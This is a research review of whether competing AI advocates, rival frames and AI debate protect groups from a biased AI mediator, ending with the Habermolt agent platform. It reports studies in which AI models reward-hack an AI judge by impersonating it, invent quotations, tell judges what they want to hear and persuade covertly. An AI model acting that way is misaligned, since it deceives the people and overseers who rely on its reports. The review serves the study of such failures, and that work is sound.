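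A further experiment separated the effects of three features of adversarial procedure: having two lawyers, having a lawyer who takes the client's side, and letting the client choose the lawyer. Each feature increased participants' satisfaction by about the same amount, but only the presence of two lawyers affected observers' satisfaction. If AI advocates have similar effects, letting factions choose their own would make the factions more satisfied but do little to reassure observers.

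Diamond and Zeisel questioned whether students represent the public, since college-educated people may be less willing to hand power to a third party. They also thought the inquisitorial procedure in some experiments was a parody of a European court.

Thibaut and Walker's explanation emphasised people's control over the proceedings, but in 1990 Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found that people thought a decision was fairer if they could comment on it, even after it was final. A contest between AI advocates could therefore feel fair to residents without giving them any more influence.

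### What courts have that AI contests may lack

Trials depend on rules that a contest between AI mediators would not have by default. A criminal trial has a defined charge, and the law determines what the prosecution must prove. A question like "How should the town spend $1 million?" has no such limits, so an advocate who is losing the argument about accidents can switch to property values.

Courts also require disclosure. American prosecutors must give the defence important evidence that favours it, and in civil cases each side can demand documents from the other before trial. Disclosure can supply the kind of clue that made adversarial questioning work in the experiment by Block and colleagues. AI advocates that interview residents privately would need a similar duty to disclose, with some protection for what residents tell them in confidence.

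Rules of evidence restrict what each side may present. American courts, for example, exclude much second-hand testimony, which gives lawyers a reason to bring the original witness to court for cross-examination. An AI advocate could claim that "many residents" are worried about crime, so the town could require a link to the comments behind every such claim.

The judge in a trial is also supposed to have no stake in the outcome. In the town, the residents who judge the contest do have a stake, because the advocates represent their interests. A neutral AI judge would solve that problem, but the residents would no longer make the decision.

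Witnesses in court also face penalties for lying, and *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested how much such penalties add to the effect of competition. Subjects answered maths problems, gaining 50 cents for each correct answer and losing 50 cents for each wrong one. Before answering, they heard from two "experts" who had seen the solution. One expert earned money when subjects were right and the other when they were wrong, but subjects didn't know which was which.

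Subjects did better than people who worked alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. They did better mainly because the experts sometimes both told the truth and subjects trusted them when they agreed. Subjects often did better still when experts had to pay a penalty for lying or when the researchers might check and correct their statements. Small penalties could be as effective as large ones. Letting the experts exchange reasons also helped, even though it didn't make them more honest.

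A town could copy these measures fairly easily by checking a random sample of its advocates' claims and fining the owner of any advocate that made a false one. But the maths problems had right answers, and the town would have no grounds to fine the owner of an advocate that truthfully described road repair only as a safer walk to school.

### Unequal resources

Even with good rules, one side may be able to afford a much better case. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure costs society less for any given level of justice, but that inquisitorial procedure can be better overall because the state controls all the spending on investigation. Under adversarial procedure, that spending depends mainly on each person's wealth, which can lead to large inequalities.

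AI could narrow this gap by giving people who can't afford a lawyer or lobbyist a competent advocate, but it could also widen the gap if one side can pay for better AI. A paving company could pay for the strongest model and have it test hundreds of arguments, while the thirty people who want a rebate use a free chatbot. Both sides would formally have an advocate, but residents might mistake the better-funded case for the stronger one.

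The town could give every faction the same model and the same budget, much as the state pays for the whole investigation in an inquisitorial court. That would equalise spending within the contest, but the paving company could still commission several traffic studies beforehand and give its advocate only the most favourable. To prevent this, the town would have to make each side disclose every study it had paid for, including those it did not use.

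## Do people resist framing better when they hear rival frames?

Rival frames usually help people resist framing, but they help much less when people find them weaker than the frames they oppose. Political scientists have tested this by showing people either one frame or several opposing frames, then asking what they think of a policy. Most of this research predates chatbots, so it shows how people handle rival frames in general. There are fewer experiments with opposing AIs, and they are more recent.

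### When opposing frames cancel

In 2004, the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault pointed out that most framing experiments had shown people only one side, whereas politicians usually have opponents who answer them. In one experiment, they asked people whether to let an extremist group hold a rally. People were more willing when they heard about free speech and less willing when they heard about the risk of violence. When they heard both arguments, the two frames largely cancelled out, and people tended to choose the side that fitted their own values.

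Suppose half the town's residents care most about safety and half care most about education. If they hear only that the road repairs would make the walk to school safer, 70 of every 100 might choose the repairs, including 20 who would have put education first if anyone had mentioned it. If they hear only about the library's reading programme, support for the repairs might fall to 30. Hearing both frames reminds everyone of what they care about, and the town splits evenly. A lone mediator could produce either lopsided result by choosing which frame to present.

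As in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, rival mediators could cancel out one mediator's frame by returning residents to the views they already held. That would protect residents from that mediator's framing, but it wouldn't tell them which project was better.

### When one frame is stronger

Sniderman and Theriault's frames were fairly evenly matched. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested the effects of unevenly matched frames. They ran experiments with adults and college students on two issues, how to manage urban growth and whether an extremist group had the right to hold a rally. Some participants saw a single frame, some saw one from each side, and others saw more frames from one side than from the other.

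Chong and Druckman also varied how strong the frames were, based on how persuasive other people had rated each one in earlier tests. On urban growth, the strong frames were preserving open space (for controls) and economic costs such as more expensive housing (against). The weak frames were building a sense of community (for) and the claim that voters don't know enough to decide such a technical matter (against).

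| What people saw | What tended to happen |
|---|---|
| One strong frame | Opinion moved towards it |
| One weak frame | Opinion moved little |
| A strong frame on each side | The frames largely cancelled |
| A strong frame against a weak one | The strong frame won, and the weak one could backfire |
| More frames on one side than the other | The numbers mattered less than the frames' strength |

So competition changed the effects of framing without removing them. In Chong and Druckman's theory, a consideration can affect someone's opinion only if they understand it and it comes to mind. If they are motivated to think it over, it must also seem relevant to them to have an effect. A lone frame works largely by bringing a consideration to mind. A rival frame gives people a reason to compare the two, and a weak frame loses its influence when they do.

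A weak frame could backfire, pushing opinion further towards the strong side than the strong frame did alone, perhaps because people took a poor argument as a sign that its side had nothing better. A mediator biased towards the roads could exploit this by adding a feeble argument for the library to its summary, which would make the summary look more balanced while slanting it further. In a contest between AIs, an incompetent advocate for the library could do the same harm by accident, leaving the library's supporters worse off than with no advocate.

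Strength in these experiments also means only that people found a frame persuasive. A frame can be strong because it is well reasoned or because it is frightening, and either kind can do well in competition. Repeating a weak frame seems to help it little, so a faction could not easily win by having its AI post the same weak point over and over.

### How much does competition reduce framing?

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing, with 64,083 participants. The average effect on attitudes was d = 0.41, and it fell to 0.18 when people also saw a competing frame.

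The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.41 means that the average person who saw the frame is more favourable than about 66 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the frame had no effect. With competing frames, d is 0.18, less than half as large, and the share is about 57 percent.

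The remaining effect can still decide a close vote. If the town were split evenly between the roads and the library, a shift of 0.18 standard deviations towards the roads would produce a result of about 57 to 43. That figure is an average, and the effect may almost disappear when the frames are evenly matched but mostly persist when a strong frame faces a weak one. The experiments with competing frames were also more realistic in general, which may explain some of the drop.

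Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing had negligible effects on behaviour, and they conclude that citizens are more competent than some scholars believe. This is less reassuring for groups that use an AI mediator, because members are asked for their opinions on the spot and their answers are the decision. In most of politics, a person whose attitude shifts still has to vote or give money before anything changes.

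Framing also seems to work differently once people have taken sides. In a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration, voters responded to frames by moving closer to the party they already supported, whichever side the frame favored (Bechtel et al., 2015, *Reality Bites*). Such voters would be hard for a mediator to steer and equally hard for a rival to bring back. The town's residents probably have much less fixed views about a surplus, which leaves them more open to both mediators.

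Competition between frames is often lopsided outside the laboratory. Chong and Wolinsky-Nahmias studied campaigns over ballot measures on growth and conservation in Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona. They argue that two-sided debate can offset framing, but that the public often hears mainly one side, and that even a contested campaign can shift opinion if one side is better organised and has more money.

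### When the rival frames arrive apart

In most of these experiments, people saw the competing frames together. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) reports two experiments in which people received opposing messages either at the same time or days or weeks apart. One experiment was on urban growth and the other was on the Patriot Act, which expanded the US government's surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001.

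Messages that arrived together neutralised each other, much as Sniderman and Theriault had found. When they arrived at different times, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the first had faded. But people who had weighed each message carefully as it came held on to their first opinion. In a later experiment, reported in *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman again found that people motivated to form strong opinions from the first frames they heard tended to defend those opinions against later ones.

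The persuasive effects of AI fade too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with an AI that was trying to change their minds. A month after they talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. Suppose the roads' advocate moves opinion by 10 points and 40 percent of that lasts a month. If an equally persuasive advocate for the library then moves opinion 10 points the other way at the end of that month, the town ends up about 6 points closer to the library than it began, only because the library's advocate went second.

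Within a single sitting, going first can give a frame more influence. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews had more influence on people's attitudes and intention to buy when people read them before the reviews than when they read them afterwards. The user reviews had about the same influence in either position. Shopping is very different from politics, but an AI mediator's summary of 300 comments is a similar kind of text. The result suggests letting residents read at least a sample of the comments before they see any mediator's summary.

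A town could deal with both problems by publishing the rival cases on the same day and randomising which one each resident sees first. Some residents would still favour whichever case they read first, but neither side would gain from it overall.

### What happens when people hear opposed AIs?

A single AI can be very persuasive when people discuss an issue with it directly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform. After a four-week settling-in period, some of them spent eight weeks with a chatbot instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In a separate survey experiment, one overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about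 ten times as much and close to the average effect of an unopposed frame.

The covert chatbot had so little effect because the subject rarely came up. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's power to persuade in experiments has not carried over to the world outside. But a group using an AI mediator has already come to discuss the issue the mediator might try to influence, so the larger figure may be the better guide. Neither condition, however, tested a mediator that quietly slants its summaries.

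Noticing a slant may not be enough to resist it. Jillian Fisher and colleagues had Americans make political decisions with the help of a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, people who spotted the bias were influenced just as much as people who didn't. The experiment used one model and measured only immediate effects.

In an experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced persuasion by about 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. A label that said only that it was an AI did not make people more alert to persuasion. This favours openly partisan AI advocates over a mediator that presents itself as neutral, since an advocate's role discloses its intent. The result also fits Diamond and Zeisel's suggestion that people discount what a partisan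 tells them.

People still listen to an AI from the other political side. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot from the same model, GPT-5.1. Each searched only news outlets on its side and had instructions to reflect that side's principles. In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, then checked four with one chatbot and four with the other. In the second, 293 people chose which chatbot to use.

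Both chatbots made people trust false headlines less and true ones more, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to the user's. The chatbot's politics made a difference only for true headlines that were politically distant from the user. A like-minded or moderate chatbot raised trust in those headlines more than an opposed one. But people also changed their ratings when a chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion. Only one chatbot checked each headline, so the experiment can't show whether a second would have caught its mistakes.

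*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and came away trusting AI more. Later corrections reversed the effect, which is good evidence that a second voice can undo the damage from a first. But the corrections were accurate and came last, and Chong and Druckman found that coming last is an advantage in itself. Even without a rival, telling the AI to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy theory. That instruction would do less against a frame that is accurate but slanted.

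*Argumentative Experience* (Lease, 2024) describes an experiment in which people read debates between several AI personas on controversial topics, while a comparison group used a search system that retrieved material for two opposing positions. An eye tracker recorded what people looked at. The debates did not significantly increase attention to opposing views or move people away from their earlier beliefs, but they offered some protection against biases that come from a person's own habits of thought. Because both groups saw more than one side, the experiment mainly shows that staging a debate adds little to presenting both positions. It did not compare either group with people who heard from only one AI.

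In *Shaping Opinion* (2026), three AI personas, a social advocate, a pragmatic legislator and an industry optimist, debated AI policy in front of an audience for 25 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of questions. The personas had to address one another's arguments directly, which should counter the tendency Riker described for each side to avoid the other's best issues. The moderator could not summarise the arguments or react to them, so no neutral voice reframed the debate for the audience. Questionnaires before and after can measure how much such a debate changes people's opinions. To find out whether it protects them from framing, researchers would also need audiences who heard only one persona.

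### Equal airtime and unequal cases

Chong and Druckman's results suggest that a frame's strength matters more than how much time it gets. Organisers of a contest between AI advocates would naturally give each faction equal time, but that will not make the contest even if the roads' advocate can talk about a child hit by a car and the rebate's advocate has only a general point about taxpayers' money. The rebate might have less support after the debate than before it.

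Time is also a poor measure of how much an AI can contribute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AIs with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in text conversations about British policy. The humans could prepare in advance, and the best won up to £1,000. Tadepalli reports that the AIs moved people's views about 5 points further than the experts did. The AIs' advantage came from supplying more information. When the researchers limited the AIs to human speed and length, coached experts did just as well.

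A faster AI can therefore fit a stronger case into the same ten minutes, so a word limit would be fairer than a time limit. Both sides would also have to use the same format. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than a written message for GPT-4o and 52 percent more for GPT-4.5. If the paving company's AI chats with residents while the rebate's supporters post a statement, the company has a large advantage even if every resident spends equal time on each. Tadepalli also cites a 2025 meta-analysis in which AI's persuasiveness varied widely, mostly with the model, the format and the topic. The town can standardise the model and the format, but the topic may suit one side better.

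The factions' arguments shouldn't be made completely equal in strength, because some cases deserve to lose. But a good case can also seem weak if it is argued badly. To tell the difference, several different AIs could each draft every faction's case. Each faction would choose its best draft, and a small sample of residents who aren't taking part in the debate would rate how persuasive it is. If the rebate's case still rates poorly after five serious attempts by different models, the case itself is probably weak. If one draft does far better than the rest, the faction had been relying on a poor advocate, and residents would otherwise have heard a weaker argument for the rebate.

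## What have experiments on AI debate found?

In AI debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, as a biased mediator might. Human judges have generally been more accurate after a debate, though the gains are modest. Results with AI judges are mixed.

### The original proposal

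In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true thing. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, AIs that learn to win debates should learn to be honest.

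A judge can settle a dispute by checking a small part of it. Suppose the judge has time to read only one of the town's 300 comments. One AI claims that 180 of them support the roads, and the other says this is false. The first AI then has to say how many of those 180 are in the first 150 comments and how many are in the last 150. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, so the second AI picks a half with a wrong count, and the first AI has to split that count in the same way. After at most nine splits, they disagree about a single comment, which the judge can read. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers.

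In theory, a judge who can check an answer quickly but hears from only one AI can settle the problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. PSPACE includes finding perfect play in any game with a reasonable limit on its length.

The paper's one experiment was much simpler. Two AIs debated which handwritten digit was in an image hidden from the judge, a small image classifier. They took turns revealing pixels, six in total. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time after a debate. Accuracy was 74.4 percent when the dishonest AI didn't have to commit to one wrong digit at the start. An advocate has similar freedom to change its story when the question is open-ended, such as one about a town's budget.

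In the original design, both AIs choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. Most later experiments assign each AI a side, so one has to defend a false answer. The town's AI advocates would be more like the AIs in these later experiments, because each faction would tell its advocate what to argue.

### Human judges and unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned them, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then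 gave up.

Participants chose the statement they believed, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. Among the 80 who dealt with a single AI, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, as 16 people corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one. Yet average confidence rose more with the single AI, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, than after a debate, when it rose from 58 to 68.

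Luck might explain some of the debate group's improvement, because the group started below the 50 percent that guessing would achieve, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. With 54 people wrong and 38 right at the start, random changes of mind would have corrected about 1.4 people for each one misled, while the debates corrected nearly five for each one misled. A bigger concern is that the group's final score of 57.6 percent is not far above guessing. The two groups' final scores are also too close for a simple comparison to be statistically significant.

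Combining people's judgements helped. The team sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. When each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. With simple majority voting, it rose by the same amount, from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. After the debate, weighting votes by confidence raised the number of groups with the right answer by only two out of 72.

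The members of these groups never spoke to each other. In a separate condition, people discussed the question for up to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. If the same holds for a town, residents could read the rival cases and vote without meeting first, at least on questions of fact.

### Judges who already have a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied a subject on which people already had strong opinions, as a town's residents may have about its roads. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views, and asked them to judge whether claims about the disease were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants, and the judges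 could ask it questions. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time.

The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after each kind of session.

| Judges' views | Two AIs debating | One AI arguing |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 before, 71.1 after | 63.4 before, 55.9 after |
| Sceptical | 62.0 before, 69.0 after | 59.3 before, 64.3 after |

Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy with a single AI, a statistically significant difference. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points and not significant (p = 0.2). A direct test of whether the advantage of debate was larger for mainstream judges was also inconclusive (p = 0.13). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and the groups differed mainly in how they responded to a single AI.

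A single AI consultant arguing for the wrong answer often led judges to abandon the right one. In 76 sessions, a judge with mainstream views started with the right answer and then heard from such a consultant. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 39.5 percent of these sessions. Sceptical judges in the same position kept it 60.9 percent of the time.

Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the correct answer, so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one AI. Someone who always expressed 50 percent confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

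These comparisons depend on how often the single AI is wrong. An AI mediator that usually got its facts right would mislead people much less often than a consultant that has to argue for a falsehood half the time. Both experiments therefore show that a rival protects people from an unreliable or dishonest AI, but not that adding a rival to a reliable one would make people more accurate.

### When AI systems are the judges

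Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. These results matter because a town might want AI judges if its residents have little time to read debates, and a system like the Habermas Machine already uses predicted votes to narrow the options.

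The team suggests that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger AI models already knew many of the answers, so they learned less from the debates. This fits the theory that competition is better at revealing facts than at settling how to interpret them.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps AI judges. In experiments on programming and logic problems, one AI proposed a solution, another said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a proposer defending its solution alone. This is a fairer comparison than the usual consultancy, because the proposer didn't have to argue for an answer it would not have given.

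Debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the team added maths problems and concluded that the judge also needs a minimum level of ability.

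A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. That is encouraging for the cheaper design in which a town keeps one mediator and adds a critic. But the critic may achieve nothing if residents treat its objections as just another opinion, so someone has to check what it says.

Carro and colleagues found that AI judges who were in the minority on a panel gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. They told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from either a true or a false belief about a topic, then had panels of three or seven read a debate and discuss it. On panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8 percent of the time and a wrong answer 17.7 percent of the time, though this difference was not statistically significant once the team took the judges' confidence into account. On panels of seven,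 the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent.

The pattern reversed when the panels contained different models with different demographic profiles. On mixed panels of seven, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. The experiment can't show whether the models or the profiles caused the reversal.

Forcing identical judges to agree was particularly harmful. Among panels whose majority started from a true belief, the share with the right answer fell from 93 percent before discussion to 82 percent after. A mediator that uses copies of one model to simulate a group's discussion could therefore lose a correct minority view while appearing to find consensus.

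### Unfair advantages between debaters

A debate can also favour one side for reasons unrelated to its case. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, held debates between four AI models on 145 questions without agreed answers, many of them moral dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one pairing. The second speaker can answer everything the first has said and has the last word.

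The simplest remedy is for both AIs to write each round at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018, along with two alternatives. One is to hold the debate twice, reversing the order the second time, which doubles the judge's reading. The other is to give the disadvantaged side extra points, as players do in the board game Go. That would be difficult in a town, because nobody would know how many votes a side gains by speaking last.

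The debaters' own leanings are harder to deal with. Before the debates, Carro and colleagues asked each model every question five times, then asked again in different words. They kept only the questions that all four models answered consistently. Every model then debated more persuasively when it argued for the side it had favoured.

The models may not have argued better for those sides. When GPT-5-chat compared a model's arguments for its own leaning with the same model's arguments against it, it rated the arguments against as clearer and more relevant. The debate judge also tended to pick the same side of a question regardless of which model argued for it, with about 85 percent consistency in the simultaneous debates. If the debaters and the judge had picked up similar leanings in training, the favoured side would have tended to win even with weaker arguments. Repeating the experiment with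 human judges would help to separate these explanations.

If the effect is real, giving every faction the same AI model would not make their advocates equal. A model that favoured libraries might argue less well for roads, and residents would have no way to notice. The town could use the researchers' method and ask each model many times, in different words, how it would spend the $1 million. A model whose answer kept changing would be a better choice than one that always chose the library.

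In the same experiment, Carro and colleagues let the models pick a side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them. The models frequently switched to the side the judge would prefer. Rival mediators can also choose their own positions, so one competing for a group's approval might tell the group what its members already think.

### Training AIs to debate

Nobody had trained the AIs in these experiments to win debates. Such training might make them more honest, which was the hope behind the original proposal, or just better at fooling judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early positive result. Its AI models practised debating against copies of themselves, and their judges became more accurate.

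In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve maths problems, using a weaker model as the judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge marks a model's answers and the model learns to get higher marks. Reward hacking means getting those marks without doing the task well.

Without a critic, the model soon began to exploit the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge, such as a statement that the judge was convinced. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained some kind of impersonation. Its marks kept rising while its accuracy fell.

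Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play two roles, one solving the problem and the other criticising the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without one. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Avoiding the collapse probably matters more than the two extra percentage points, because most real tasks have no answer key to show when to stop training.

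The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, even though the reply was often aggressive. Kenton and colleagues think that training on debates will lead the players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

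Instructions did little to prevent this. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution. The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers, but it gradually learned to ignore this instruction and solve the problems, since correct solutions were more likely to win.

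In a 2026 experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on maths problems with a weaker judge, but had less success in protecting the judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model at the start, so it had little to learn about solving or criticising them.

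The practical lesson for AI mediators is to check what the system was rewarded for in training, as well as its prompt. A company could reward an advocate in training for winning votes and then instruct it to be fair. If the advocate is like the critic in these experiments, the training will affect its behavior more than the instruction will.

### Debating which question to ask

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose a question that has a correct answer. But disputes about framing are often about which question to ask. One resident may want to know which project would prevent more accidents, and another which would help more children. Even if a debate answered both questions correctly, the residents would still disagree about which answer should decide the budget.

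Even if lies are easier to refute than to sustain, that gives little protection against a description that is slanted but true. If a mediator falsely claims that 180 comments support the roads, a rival can expose the lie by showing the judge one comment that doesn't. But a slanted, truthful description of the repairs contains no lie to expose, so the rival can only offer another description and argue that it matters more.

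In its original form, debate could do more to bring up missing options. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one AI recommends a holiday in Alaska and its rival proposes Bali. Because debaters can propose any answer, one can raise an option that the other left out, like the rebate. They could not do this in the experiments with human judges, where the judges chose between two statements or decided whether a claim was true. Even in the original design, both AIs receive the question at the start, so they can argue about where to go on holiday but not about whether the money would be better spent on a new roof.

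The 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues used questions without correct answers, but the judge was an AI choosing between two fixed options. The experiment could measure which side won, but not whether the decision was better. In their 2026 experiment, the team avoided politically polarised topics because a change of mind would show that a debate was persuasive, but not that it had improved anyone's judgement. Kenton and colleagues warn that AI judges may be much worse at telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones when there is no objective answer.

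An experiment on framing could work without a correct answer by extending the test for steering suggested earlier, in which researchers give the same comments to different mediators and compare the outcomes. Researchers could run the test with many groups and, in half of them, let a rival AI challenge the mediator's question and propose another before anyone voted. If choices varied less between mediators in those groups than in the others, the rival would have reduced the mediator's framing power.

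## What happens when every participant has an AI agent?

Giving every participant an AI agent extends the advocate design from factions to individuals, so nobody has to sort residents into factions. If any agent can also propose an option, a single mediator can no longer keep the tax rebate off the ballot. But the agents have to represent their users accurately and work together well enough to reach a decision, and early results on both are mixed.

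### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website on which AI agents deliberate for their users. Low, Duys and colleagues reported in *HABERMOLT* (May 2026) that the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

An agent first interviews its user and saves notes on the user's values in a text file, which serves as its memory. It can then work alone, checking the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets and joining those on which it judges that it knows the user well enough. In each one, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf and reads everyone else's. If it judges that an important position is missing, it may write its own candidate for the consensus statement. It also ranks all the candidates. A user can instead send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case the agent first interviews the user about that topic.

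In the Habermas Machine, one model writes every candidate statement and another predicts how people would rank them. On Habermolt, each user's agent does both jobs and can also start a new deliberation, so participants can also choose the question.

The designers keep some framing power through the instructions they give the agents. They tell an agent writing a candidate statement to look for common ground across all the opinions. In the town, that instruction would discourage a rebate supporter's agent from simply proposing a rebate.

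Like the Habermas Machine, Habermolt uses the Schulze method to count the rankings. Suppose nine agents rank three statements, one for the roads, one for the library and one for the rebate.

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Roads | Library | Rebate |
| 3 | Library | Rebate | Roads |
| 2 | Rebate | Roads | Library |

The roads beat the library by 6 to 3, the library beats the rebate by 7 to 2, and the rebate beats the roads by 5 to 4. This is a cycle, so the method also counts indirect victories. The roads have a chain of victories over the rebate, because the roads beat the library and the library beats the rebate. A chain is as strong as the smallest winning vote in it, here 6. The rebate's direct victory over the roads has a strength of only 5, so the roads rank above the rebate. The roads also rank above the library, because their direct victory has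 a strength of 6 and the library's best chain back, through the rebate, has a strength of 5. The roads therefore win, which in effect overrules the rebate's 5 to 4 victory, the narrowest of the three results.

Agents can add statements at any time, and Habermolt places each new one in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but it can affect the result when there are few statements. If a fourth statement entered in second place on all nine rankings above, it would beat each of the others, because none of them is the first choice of more than four agents. It would become the group's consensus before any agent but its author had read it. Later rankings could correct this, but if a town closed the vote at a fixed time, agents would have a reason to submit a statement just before the deadline.

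### Representative but vague winners

Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods, using the same opinions from ten deliberations. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, read each participant's profile and opinion, then chose between a method's statement and a baseline that one model had written in a single step. Habermolt had the highest win rate of any method with both judges, at 62 percent with GPT and 93 percent with Claude.

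The winning statements were also vague, averaging 2.2 and 1.5 on the judges' five-point scale of how ready a statement was to put into practice. A score of 2 describes a statement like "AI systems should be transparent and accountable", which doesn't say who should do what. The agents produced these winners despite instructions to rank vague statements low.

The most practical statements, with scores of 3.9 and 2.9, came from a single model told to be specific. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly practical, because naming an actor or a deadline loses some people's support. But their judges disagreed about this. The GPT judge chose the specific statements over the baseline only 26 percent of the time, while the Claude judge chose them 87 percent of the time, almost as often as it chose Habermolt's.

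The most useful comparison for agenda control is with a method in which one model wrote 15 deliberately different statements and the agents only ranked them. The winning statements beat the baseline in 24 percent of comparisons according to one judge and 36 percent according to the other. This is some evidence for letting participants' agents write the options. But Habermolt's agents wrote and ranked their statements over weeks, while the other method had a single round. No user rated any of the statements, and the judges relied on the same kind of profiles the agents had used to rank them.

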